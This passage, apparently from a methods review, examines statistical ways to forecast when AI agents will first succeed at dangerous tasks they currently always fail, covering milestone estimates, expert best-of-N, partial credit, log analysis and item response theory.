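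Engineers choose the thresholds as they go, so that each conditional probability is moderate. Zuev gives 10% as a common choice, and *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) gives a range of 10% to 30%. A lower value would be hard to measure, and a higher one would require too many stages. Evaluators could space milestones the same way, but they would need some trial runs first.

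Two features of subset simulation are harder to copy when testing agents. First, every stage in subset simulation is necessary, because a roof cannot move 30 centimetres without passing 20, but an agent may find a way to complete a task without reaching every milestone. Second, subset simulation starts each stage from simulated cases that passed the previous one. If a person prepares the starting state for an agent instead, that state may be tidier than any the agent would reach on its own, or may commit the agent to an approach it would not have chosen. The formula for P(task) is therefore exact only if every milestone is necessary and the prepared states are representative of those the agent would reach.

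*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive multilevel splitting, a close relative of subset simulation, to language models. At each level, the method discards the lowest-scoring samples and makes varied copies of the rest. It needs a score that shows how close each failed sample came to succeeding, and such a score is hard to define for a long agent task.

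### A test against known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both of DeepMind's methods on ten tasks that the agents could sometimes complete, so they could compare the estimates with measured success rates. They adapted four of the tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions for AI assistants. Each task had between two and eight milestones. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 for four tasks and GPT-4o for the other six. They did 100 complete runs of each task and 100 runs of each milestone. Each run at a later milestone continued from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, rather than from a state written by hand.

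They graded the complete runs in two ways. The stricter method required a correct answer at every milestone, in order, while the other required only a correct final answer.

| Task | Correct at every milestone | Correct final answer | Milestone estimate (upper limit) | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit and rerun a script | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 20% | 25% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 0.0% |
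| Fibonacci calculation | 27% | 29% | 24.8% (32.8%) | 1.7% |
| Debug a program | 30% | 40% | 36.4% (45.2%) | 5.0% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 38% | 48% | 31.7% (39.8%) | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt through files | 46% | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Quantities of freon | 58% | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 13.8% |
| Food sales data | 73% | 95% | 76.9% (84.4%) | 5.5% |
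| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates were good under the stricter grading, where only the script task's success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, the measured rate fell outside the interval for seven of the ten tasks, and the estimate was too low each time.

Two of those seven misses could be chance. On the marathon and Collatz tasks, the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the upper limit, and a rate based on 100 runs can easily be off by four points. But all ten estimates were below the measured rate, so the overall pattern is clear. On the scavenger hunt, the agent found the final answer twice as often as the milestones predicted.

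Højmark and colleagues explain that the method counts only runs that follow the planned route, so it can underestimate a model's chance of success. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the one before, which favours the method. They expect larger errors on realistic work such as debugging a large program, where an agent can fix the faults in many orders. An underestimate delays the warning, and the error may grow as models improve, if more capable models find more routes that the evaluators did not foresee.

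Only the script task had a success rate low enough to require the milestone method. The agents completed each of the other nine tasks at least a quarter of the time, so ordinary testing would have been enough. On the script task, the estimate was about 30 times too low when runs were graded by final answer, and ten times too low under the stricter grading. The starting states probably contributed to the error, since only seven runs had passed the first milestone and any flaws in those runs carried over. When the team started from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%, higher than either measured rate. One task is not enough to show how accurate the method is for rare successes, but it shows how much the estimate can depend on the starting state. The experiment also did not use the estimates to predict a later model's results, so it does not show how much lead time the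 method would give.

Multiplying success rates can also produce an estimate that is too high. *Mind2Act World* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that control a simulated robot. The best agent succeeded in 52.7% of runs on tasks that mainly required memory and reasoning, and in 39.0% on tasks that mainly required precise movement. The product is 20.6%, but the agent succeeded in only 12.0% of runs on tasks that combined the two demands. This shows the danger of multiplying scores from unrelated tests as if they were conditional success rates. It does not directly test the milestone method, because the combined tasks were different and longer, and the two success rates came from separate tasks rather than successive steps of one.

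Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out a related gap in safety claims based on milestones. A low product limits the risk in real use only if the agent does at least as well from the prepared states as from any state it might reach by itself, and the milestone tests do not check this.

### Expert best-of-N

Evaluators use expert best-of-N for steps that the agent never completes on its own. For each action, they sample *N* candidates from the model and sort them by the probability the model gave them. An expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. Evaluators score picking the *i*-th action as log₂(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, which is meant to measure how much information the expert supplied. The first action counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the third as 3.6.

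The cost comes from information theory, in which it takes −log₂ *q* bits to specify an option that has probability *q*. Phuong and colleagues assume that the *i*-th action has a probability of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These fractions add up to 1. Multiplying them over the whole run gives the estimated success rate:

P(task) ≈ 1/(*i*₁(*i*₁ + 1)) × 1/(*i*₂(*i*₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(*i*ₖ(*i*ₖ + 1)).

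If a task takes three actions and the expert picks the first, third and second on the list, the help amounts to 1 + 3.6 + 2.6 = 7.2 bits. The estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6 = 1/144, or 0.7%.

These fractions do not depend on how many of the sampled actions would have worked. If all of them would have, the agent needs no help and the step should multiply the estimate by 1, but expert best-of-N multiplies it by 1/2, the highest value the formula allows. An agent that makes no mistakes in ten steps therefore gets an estimate of 1/1,024.

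Højmark and colleagues explain the error in terms of importance sampling, a technique for studying rare events by sampling them more often. The analyst corrects for this by weighting each sample by the ratio of its true probability to its probability under the altered sampling. Expert best-of-N also makes success more common, but it uses a fixed fraction in place of that ratio. A better weight would be the share of sampled actions that make progress, which is close to 1 on an easy step.

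In Højmark and colleagues' test, which used three guided runs per task and 16 sampled actions at each step, the estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured success rates. The agent succeeded at repeatedly doubling a number 96% of the time, but the estimate was 0.4%, which is the result of halving 100% eight times. The script task was by far the hardest, yet its estimate was twice as high as the one for the doubling task. The researchers left failed guided runs out of the averages, which should have raised the estimates, but they were still too low.

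On a hard step, the weight can instead be too high. The list is ordered by probability, so a correct action that appears only once among 16 samples may still come first and get a weight of 1/2.

No formula can convert the number of bits into a reliable success rate, because the bits also depend on the number of steps. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate, so the easy task eventually has the same total as a hard one. If the total for a fixed task falls from one model to the next, that might still be a sign of progress. But it would also fall if the newer model took fewer, longer actions, and nobody in this experiment tested the trend in bits across models.

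Expert best-of-N works on tasks that have no natural milestones, and it can lead an agent to rare behaviour that ordinary sampling would miss. However, it requires an expert to read a list of options at every step.

### Three measurements called partial credit

Evaluators use the term partial credit for three measurements. Conditional success is the rate at which an agent completes a step when it starts from a prepared state, as in the milestone method. Steps reached is the share of steps it completes in a free run, which starts at the beginning and continues until the agent finishes or stops. A rubric score is the grade a person or another model gives the work's quality, using a list of criteria.

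The number of steps reached is the easiest measure to obtain, because it comes from runs the evaluator has already made. When success rates are near zero, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recommends that the main measure be a version that weights each step by its importance. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on websites, measures the share of requirements an agent meets and counts a requirement as failed if the agent missed its prerequisite. *OptionWorld* (2026), which tests AI personal assistants, arranges its criteria in a sequence from noticing a problem to confirming that it is solved, so the score shows where progress stopped. AISI also counts completed steps in its simulated attacks on computer networks.

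This measure can mislead a forecaster when one late step is much harder than the others. In the following made-up example, three successive models attempt a task with five steps:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional success on each of steps 1 to 4 | 50% | 80% | 99% |
| Conditional success on step 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average share of steps reached | 19% | 47% | 78% |
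| Success on the whole task | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The share of the five steps that models complete cannot go above 80% until some model can do the fifth. The share rises quickly at first, so a forecaster who extended the trend would expect the next model to succeed at the whole task, which may well be a false alarm. Once the share levels off near 80%, it doesn't help the forecaster either, because it would be the same whether the next model was close to doing the fifth step or nowhere near.

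Counting the steps reached can also hide real ability. An agent that always fails at the first step scores zero, even if it could do the other four every time. If its developers fix that weakness, its success rate goes from 0% to 100%, a jump that free runs would not have predicted. Conditional success avoids both errors because it tests the late steps directly. It can forecast the success rate of the whole task if the milestones are necessary and the agent sometimes passes each of them. If the agent never passes one of them, the estimate for the whole task is still zero, but the evaluator knows which step to study.

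Rubric scores are the least suitable for forecasting a capability, because they can rise for reasons unrelated to it. A failed exploit might earn marks for a sensible plan and well-organised code. On *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, Qwen3.7-Plus had the fewest zeros of any AI agent, on 38% of tasks, but GLM-5.2 scored above 50 most often, on 14% of tasks. Avoiding a zero and doing a task well are partly different skills, so a forecaster cannot assume that the first model to score above zero will be the first to succeed fully.

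The choice of grader can also change a rubric score. In the multi-turn tasks of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, Claude Opus met all the requirements most often with either of two AI graders. Opus also had the highest average score when OpenAI's Sol graded, but Gemini led by 0.005 when Opus graded. Differences this small are inconclusive, but a forecaster should still keep the same grader when following a rubric score over time.

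### Telling apart agents that never succeed

A forecaster needs partial credit to distinguish agents that all have a success rate of zero. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from 35 science experiments in a simulated laboratory. The agent has to operate a robot arm, read the instruments through cameras and submit a result. It receives a process score from 0 to 100, based on six milestones. On most tasks, it gets 10 points each for touching the apparatus, preparing it, taking a first valid reading and taking enough readings, and 30 each for a correct result and for tidying up afterwards.

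Four of the seven agents never succeeded on the five tasks that required the best possible design, such as the strongest bridge. Their process scores still differed: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 30, Qwen3.8-Max 25, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash 16 each. The same four agents also failed all 12 of the more advanced measurement tasks, where DeepSeek and Kimi both scored about 32, GLM 12.5 and Qwen 10. Qwen ranked second among the four on the design tasks but last on the measurement tasks, so an agent's process score on one kind of task is a poor guide to its score on another.

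Over all 35 tasks, the seven agents rank in the same order by process score as by success rate. Part of this agreement is automatic, because a successful run earns all 100 points. On failed runs alone, the three strongest agents average about 38 to 42 points, DeepSeek and Kimi 27 to 29, and Qwen and GLM 15 to 16. Process scores on failed runs can therefore separate strong agents from weak ones, but they do not reliably rank agents of similar strength.

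Gao and colleagues also gave the four weaker agents a set of ready-made skills for grasping and moving objects. DeepSeek and Kimi then succeeded on the design tasks for the first time, at 10% each, while Qwen and GLM stayed at zero. Before getting the skills, DeepSeek had the highest process score of the four, but Kimi scored lower than Qwen. Both successes came on the same task, so this is weak evidence about whether process scores predict which agent will succeed first.

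Another experiment shows that one weakness can completely hide an agent's other abilities. On five of the measurement tasks, DeepSeek and Kimi never succeeded when they had to control the robot arm. When software carried out every operation they chose, DeepSeek succeeded 80% of the time and Kimi 70%. The samples were probably small, since each task's success rate was 0%, 50% or 100%, but increases this large are unlikely to be luck. Giving the models only written instructions for the experiment made no difference. For a dangerous task, a similar test would show what a model could do if a person or a better tool carried out the step it can't do itself.

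Help can also make an agent do worse. When Gao and colleagues provided both the software and the written instructions, success rates fell to 70% for DeepSeek and 40% for Kimi. The agents followed the instructions without adapting to conditions on the bench, and would, for example, read a pointer before it had stopped moving. A prepared state could have a similar effect if it commits an agent to someone else's plan.

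### Progress in the logs

All these scores depend on evaluators deciding in advance which steps matter. They can also look for other signs of progress in an agent's log, the record of what it read, wrote and did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that final scores can miss "hidden progress" on difficult tasks. Its example comes from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which collected the logs of 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, runs in which agents wrote tests for their own code tended to do better at intermediate stages but not on the final score, because hardly any agent solved a whole problem.

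Writing tests might therefore be a precursor of success, but an evaluator cannot confirm this from the logs alone. Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to compare how often a behaviour occurs in successful and failed runs before drawing conclusions from it. When every run has failed, there are no successful runs to compare, so the evaluator can link the behaviour only to intermediate steps or to success on easier tasks. False alarms are also a risk, because someone who searches thousands of pages of logs for signs of ability will probably find some.

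Logs are more immediately useful for finding zeros caused by a faulty test. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, which simulates customer service for an airline, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of its 50 tasks. After they removed those tasks, the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts rose, on average, from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was to be expected, because they had started by looking at tasks that almost every agent failed.

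Long logs take so long to read that evaluators usually need help from AI models. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these models are expensive and make mistakes, but argue that recognising a behaviour in a log is much easier than completing the task. In the airline study, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but also flagged 12 that the human reviewers considered sound. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 24 and 9. The human reviewers may also be wrong about some tasks, since a separate team that checked the same benchmark by hand disagreed with them on 9 of the 50. AI models can therefore narrow down which logs a person should read, but too many of their flags are wrong for a forecaster to rely on them alone.

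## The view that easier tasks show the distance still to go

When an AI model scores zero on a dangerous task, an evaluator can learn more by testing it on a ladder, a set of items of rising, measured difficulty that leads up to that task. Unlike partial credit, a ladder is useful even when every failed run on the hard task looks the same. The statistics come from item response theory (IRT), a family of models that educational testers use to place test-takers' abilities and items' difficulties on one scale. If the dangerous task has a known place on that scale, the evaluator can see how far the AI model still has to go.

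### Ability and difficulty on one scale

The simplest IRT model, which carries the name of the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty *b*. The probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − *b*))).

When ability equals difficulty, the test-taker succeeds half the time. The scale is measured in logits, and a gain of one logit multiplies the odds of success (the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing) by about 2.7.

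| Ability minus difficulty | Success rate | Chance that 10 attempts all fail | Chance that 100 attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67% | 94% | 51% |
| −4 | 1.8% | 83% | 16% |
| −3 | 4.7% | 62% | 0.8% |
| −2 | 12% | 28% | under 0.001% |
| −1 | 27% | 4% | under 0.001% |
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

A model whose ability is 5 logits below an item's difficulty will fail 100 attempts in a row about half the time. The next two logits of progress raise its success rate by only 4 percentage points, while the last two before its ability matches the item's difficulty raise it by 38. Steady growth in ability can therefore produce a sudden rise in the success rate, as it does on tasks with many steps. A forecaster who knew that the item was 5 logits away and that each new model gained one logit could predict which model would succeed half the time.

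Easier items also take much less compute to measure a model's ability than tasks it always fails. In the Rasch model, one attempt at an item gives P(1 − P) units of information about ability, where P is the chance of success. This is highest when P is 50%. An attempt at an item of that difficulty gives about 38 times as much information as an attempt at an item 5 logits harder.

Items also differ in how sharply success depends on ability. The two-parameter model adds a discrimination *a* for each item:

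P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

A model 5 units below an item's difficulty succeeds 7.6% of the time if the item's discrimination, *a*, is 0.5, 0.67% if *a* is 1, and 0.005% if *a* is 2. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) fitted an item response model to the answers of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks and found that discriminations varied about tenfold within every benchmark. A forecaster therefore needs to know an item's discrimination as well as its difficulty.

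Abilities and difficulties can't be observed directly, so software estimates them together by finding the values that make the whole table of successes and failures most probable. Suppose, for example, that 30 models solve item A but not item B, and 4 solve B but not A. Under the Rasch model, the expected ratio of these counts is exp(*b*_B − *b*_A), whatever the models' abilities, so B is harder than A by about ln(30/4), or 2.0 logits. Adding the same amount to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so analysts have to choose where to put the zero.

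Estimates of question difficulty are very stable with enough test-takers. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) split 1,000 open-weight models into two random halves and used each half to estimate the difficulty of 14,042 exam questions. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99.

### The item that nobody has solved

If no model solves B in the example with items A and B, the estimated difference becomes ln(30/0), which is infinite. The same thing happens in a full fit. If every model fails an item, the probability of that result is the product of 1/(1 + exp(θ − *b*)) over all the attempts, which keeps rising towards 1 as *b* increases. No finite difficulty therefore fits best, and the data give only a lower bound. For example, if a model fails an item 100 times, an evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence only that the item is at least about 3.5 logits above the model's ability.

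The main obstacle to using a ladder is that easier tasks provide no information about the dangerous task's difficulty, *b*. The distance to that task is *b* − θ, so it remains unknown however precisely the easier tasks measure the model's ability, θ.

Many analysts leave out items that every model fails. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software. It left out the 27 tasks that no run had solved and fitted the two-parameter model to the other 473. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise removed items on which every model got the same result. This is sensible for comparing existing models, because an item that they all fail cannot separate them, but it removes the tasks a forecaster cares about.

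*CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) has 250 tasks in which an agent must find and repair security flaws that the researchers inserted into real software. Eleven agents made four attempts at each task. A Rasch model fitted to the results rates 66 tasks as harder than the ability of the strongest agent, Claude Opus 5.5, giving it less than an even chance on each. Refitting the model to resampled data gave a range of 48 to 78 such tasks.

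That count includes both tasks that some agent had solved and tasks that none had. Of the 250 tasks, 20 had not been solved by any agent, so at least 46 of the 66 had been, and the results contain evidence of how hard those are. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues mark the unsolved tasks on their chart but do not explain how they assigned them finite difficulties, which cannot be estimated from the outcomes alone.

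The published curves allow a rough lower bound on the difficulty of an unsolved task. On a task of median difficulty, they give the four leading agents a 77% chance of success, the middle two 61% and the weakest five 42%, so the best group is about 1.5 logits above the worst. If those abilities are right, 44 failures in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that a task's difficulty is at least about 2 logits above the leading agents' ability. Their success rate on an unsolved task could be zero, or it could be as high as 12%, in which case the next model may well solve it.

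An analyst can still estimate a finite difficulty for an unsolved item by supplying a prior, an assumption about how likely each difficulty was before anyone saw the results. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) used the default prior in a common software package, a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose ten models of ability 0 each try an item once and fail. With that prior, the most probable difficulty is 1.6, and the predicted success rate for another such model is 16%. Widening the standard deviation to 3 raises the difficulty to 3.3 and lowers the predicted rate to under 4%. Even after a hundred failures, the two priors give very different estimates, 3.4 and 5.2.

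Much of the forecast therefore comes from the prior. The default prior implies that only about one task in forty is more than two units harder than average. If a benchmark's designers have included some extremely hard tasks, this prior will underestimate their difficulty, and a forecaster who relies on it will raise false alarms.

Priors make estimates more stable for items that some models have solved, but they do not make the estimate for an unsolved item any more accurate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted their statistical model separately to two halves of their set of language models, to see whether the items that discriminated best in one half also did so in the other. On AdvBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, the top 25 items kept 28% of their estimated discrimination without priors and 68% with them. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs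 Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) also used priors to stabilize its estimates, because it had only 24 models from which to estimate two parameters per item.

### Difficulty from human completion time

METR's time horizon avoids the problem by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. METR collected completion times for 170 tasks from people who had the relevant expertise but no prior knowledge of the specific task. An AI system's horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes with 50% probability. In IRT terms, the logarithm of the human time replaces *b*, and the logarithm of the horizon replaces θ. A task that no model has solved still gets a finite difficulty if a person has completed it. If an agent has a horizon of 2 hours and a task takes an expert 32 hours, the agent's horizon would have to double four times to match the task's length.

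This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) tested this by fitting the two-parameter model to results from METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, without using data on how long people had taken. On METR's tasks, the fitted difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time and accounted for 81% of the variation in that logarithm. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponded to a 2.26-fold increase in human time.

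Liu and colleagues use the line to estimate how long people would need for tasks that nobody has timed. A forecaster would instead use it to estimate difficulty from human time. The 32-hour task's difficulty is then 3.4 units above the ability of an agent with a 2-hour horizon. The agent should succeed about 3% of the time if the task's discrimination is 1, but only about 0.1% of the time if it is 2, and human completion times do not show which value is right.

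The line is also untested on tasks that no model has solved, where a forecaster needs it most. Liu and colleagues restricted their analysis of Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, to those that at least one model had solved, because they considered the difficulty estimates for the others unreliable. They also lost information about rare successes in METR's repeated trials by counting a task as solved only if the model succeeded in at least half of its trials, so a success rate of 40% went into the fit as a failure.

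People and models can find different things hard. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested language models on Dutch word puzzles, with three human judgments for each puzzle. Models generally did better on puzzles where more of the human judgments were correct, which supports using human difficulty as a guide. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three judgments were wrong, and inspecting those puzzles revealed no single explanation. If a dangerous task is also hard for people but solvable by models, a forecast based on human difficulty will predict the capability too late.

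Completion times from competitions have further problems. Cybench measures difficulty by how long the first team took to solve a challenge after its release. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* points out that teams choose which challenges to attempt first, that some of the time may be spent running a slow calculation, and that different competitions attract teams of different skill. The most dangerous tasks may have no human completion time, because nobody has done them or because nobody should.

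### Difficulty judged from the task itself

SOLVE is Irregular's attempt to score the difficulty of security challenges without holding a competition. An expert who knows the solution rates how hard it is to read the code, find the flaw and write the exploit, and how much specialist knowledge the challenge requires. A formula combines these ratings into a score from 0 to 10 that stays close to the rating of the hardest component. Irregular wants to use the scores to say, for example, that a model reliably solves challenges at level 3, struggles at level 5 and cannot solve those at level 7.

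Irregular checked SOLVE scores on 16 challenges from a 2023 competition with 2,073 registered teams. The scores accounted for about 83% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of teams that solved each challenge (plus one, because nobody solved one of the challenges). This is a good result, but the sample is small and the test-takers were people. Irregular acknowledges that a challenge's difficulty may differ for models and people. The expert scoring a challenge also has to know what the flaw is, so SOLVE cannot score a challenge in which the agent must find a vulnerability that nobody knows about.

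Researchers have also trained statistical models to predict task difficulty. In *Agent psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) modelled the difficulty of coding tasks as a function of their features, instead of estimating it separately for each task, to predict results on tasks that no agent had attempted. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, extended the idea to 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. They fitted a Rasch model to the results of 497 agents to estimate each task's true difficulty. They then tried to predict that difficulty from the task description, from reasoning that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about the task, and from how uncertain smaller models were about each token of that reasoning.

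Krsteski and Meyer found that a common measure of accuracy, the AUC, makes such predictions look much better than they are. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted score than a randomly chosen failure. Predictions using their fitted difficulties had an AUC of 0.937, but predictions that gave every task the same difficulty still had an AUC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones whatever the task. A respectable AUC may therefore contain no information about which tasks are hard.

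They used rank correlation instead, which is 1 if the predicted order is perfect and about 0 if it is random. With all features combined, the correlation was 0.399 when the training data included other tasks from the same benchmark and 0.225 when it did not. If difficulties follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.225 means the predictor puts two tasks in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A newly built test of a dangerous capability is much closer to the second case.

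Krsteski and Meyer predicted how hard each task was relative to the others in its benchmark. On a benchmark where every score is zero, even a perfect predictor of this kind would show only which task is likely to be solved first, not how many logits away models are from solving it. Their method may be more useful for finding faulty tasks, since a task that agents fail far more often than its description would suggest may be impossible.

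### Linking through shared models

Exam boards compare two papers by including some of the same questions in both. AI researchers can do something similar with models that have taken several benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models to put 38 benchmarks on one scale. They treated each benchmark as a single item:

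score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is smaller if the benchmark's tasks vary more in difficulty. They kept only models with scores on more than three benchmarks, so that the links would be strong, and set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to zero.

Models that get the same score on a hard benchmark can differ on the common scale. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is more capable. Their scores on easier benchmarks show the difference, and results from other models place those benchmarks on the same scale as harder ones. On Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

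Linking improves the measurement of ability, but a benchmark on which every model scores zero still has no finite difficulty estimate. A score just above zero is hard to interpret too. If a model gets 2%, the formula implies that α(*D* − *C*) is 3.9. The benchmark could be 3.9 units above the model with a slope of 1, or 1.3 units above it with a slope of 3. Distinguishing between these possibilities requires scores from models far enough up the curve. Ho and colleagues think their estimates for the hardest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because most scores on those benchmarks come from the flat part of the curve. If so, a forecaster who relied on these estimates would expect success later than it came.

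Ho and colleagues also connected their scale to METR's. Among models with both measurements, capability was linearly related to the logarithm of the time horizon and accounted for 85% of its variation. On that line, the four doublings between a 2-hour horizon and a 32-hour task equal 0.75 units of capability, or about 70% of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. This is the most complete method so far for estimating how far away an unsolved task is, because it uses easier benchmarks to measure the model's ability and human completion time to measure the task's difficulty. Converting that distance into a date or an amount of compute also requires a forecast of how fast ability grows, and it works only if general capability is what limits the model on that task.

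### Whether one scale fits

All these methods assume that a single number describes a model's ability. The evidence suggests this approximation is useful for general performance but poor for particular skills. Ho and colleagues' scale predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On a test of identifying where images were taken, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. In CWE-bench, Claude Opus 5.5 repaired 33 programs that GPT-6 Astra never repaired, and Astra repaired 17 that Opus never did. Luck accounts for some of this, since each agent had only four attempts per task. But different agents also led on different classes of weakness, and Astra ranked first on cryptography despite ranking fourth overall.

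Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a worse fit in their safety benchmarks, where one factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' scores and three explained 77%. But these benchmarks are an unusually hard case. Some reward refusing harmful requests and one rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, so a model that becomes more cautious does better on some and worse on the other. Capability tests probably have more in common.

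An agent's ability also depends on its scaffold. Using SWE-bench Verified data on models that had each run in several scaffolds, Bulut found that the model accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, the scaffold for 14%, and the particular pairing for 5%. The effect of a pairing can still be large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in one company's scaffold, while GPT-4o scored 26% in that scaffold and 38% to 39% in two others. An evaluator who measures ability on easy items with one scaffold and then forecasts the hard task with another is treating two different agents as the same one.

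A deeper objection is that ability may not be a single quantity. The Rasch model treats it as one, so progress of any kind brings every item closer. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe alternatives from educational testing, including one in which each item requires a set of separate skills. A test-taker who has all of them succeeds except for occasional slips, and one who lacks any of them can only guess. Nobody can guess an exploit, so a model that lacks one of the skills will keep scoring zero however much it improves at everything else, just as it would if it couldn't do one step of a long task. On a Rasch scale, the exploit would still seem to come steadily nearer, so a forecaster could raise a false alarm with each new model. Milestone tests are better suited to this case.

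Jo and Wilson also question the assumption that errors are random. IRT treats two attempts by the same model as separate draws with the same probability of success. But AI models can fail consistently because of how a question is worded, what else is in the prompt, or which settings the evaluator chose. A hundred attempts with one wording may then provide little more information than one attempt, and the 51% in the first row of the table above would not apply.

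IRT was also designed for exams with thousands of candidates and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have many items and few models. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 combinations of conditions based on six benchmarks. Traditional fitting methods could become impractical on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable estimates of item difficulty, and even unreliable model rankings, when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve. Bulut reports that these methods recovered item parameters poorly with 30 test-takers, which is more than most dangerous-capability tests have.

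Other results are more encouraging. Bulut's simulations had between 27 and 54 runs, and the estimated difficulties had a correlation of 0.96 with the true ones. But the conditions were favourable, because Bulut generated the abilities from bell curves and fitted a Rasch model to data that followed one. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, concluded that 12 models were enough for stable estimates on the non-agentic benchmarks they studied, because leaving out any one model changed little. They had chosen models of widely different abilities and run each one up to 32 times per item, which gives much more information than a single pass or fail. Their test shows that the estimates are stable, but not that they are correct. These results suggest that forecasters should include weak models as well as strong ones, and run them repeatedly on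 the hardest items.

Sun and colleagues also examined whether a benchmark has enough items at each level of difficulty. They rescaled difficulties to run from 0 to 1 and measured the widest gap between neighbouring items. They prove that if a model improves only within a range of difficulty no wider than this gap, the benchmark cannot be relied on to detect the improvement, however many times the evaluator repeats the test. They found that large gaps were common in 25 popular benchmarks. Adding three items they wrote to fall inside the gaps reduced the total width of the three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

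The theorem covers the worst case, in which an AI model can improve on items of one difficulty and nowhere else. The Rasch model rules this out. A gain of one logit raises the success rate on an item 2 logits above the AI model's ability from 12% to 27%, so progress would show up on the items on either side of a gap. Gaps are therefore most harmful when the assumption of a single scale already fails. Data from solved items cannot measure the gap that matters most to a forecaster, which is the one between the hardest item that anyone has solved and the dangerous task.

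### Tiers without measured difficulty

Evaluators often label tasks as easy, medium or hard, but these labels may not reliably show how far a model is from solving the harder tasks. In Irregular's *FrontierCyber* benchmark, models attack real phones, databases and other systems, with no planted flaw and no set route. Since nobody knows the solution in advance, Irregular predicts each challenge's difficulty from features such as the programming language, the system's defences and how closely security researchers have already examined it. It uses the predictions to sort challenges into four tiers, then checks them against what models manage to do.

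Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives the results of two OpenAI models on the same version of the benchmark, which had 226 challenges:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% | 2.3 |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 0.9 |
| Hard | 17% | 39% | 1.1 |
| Elite | 0% | 0% | not measurable |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 14%, 15% and 17% on the first three tiers, so they were about equally difficult for it. From those scores, one would have expected it to solve some challenges in the next tier, Elite, but it solved none. The tier labels were therefore not a calibrated scale of difficulty, even though Irregular had based them on much more than an author's impression.

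The tiers are out of order for Astra too, since it did better on Hard than on Medium. Easy and Medium were also 1.4 logits apart for Astra but almost level for Sol. If the items within each tier were equally difficult and all the tiers lay on a single scale, a more able model would gain the same number of logits on every tier.

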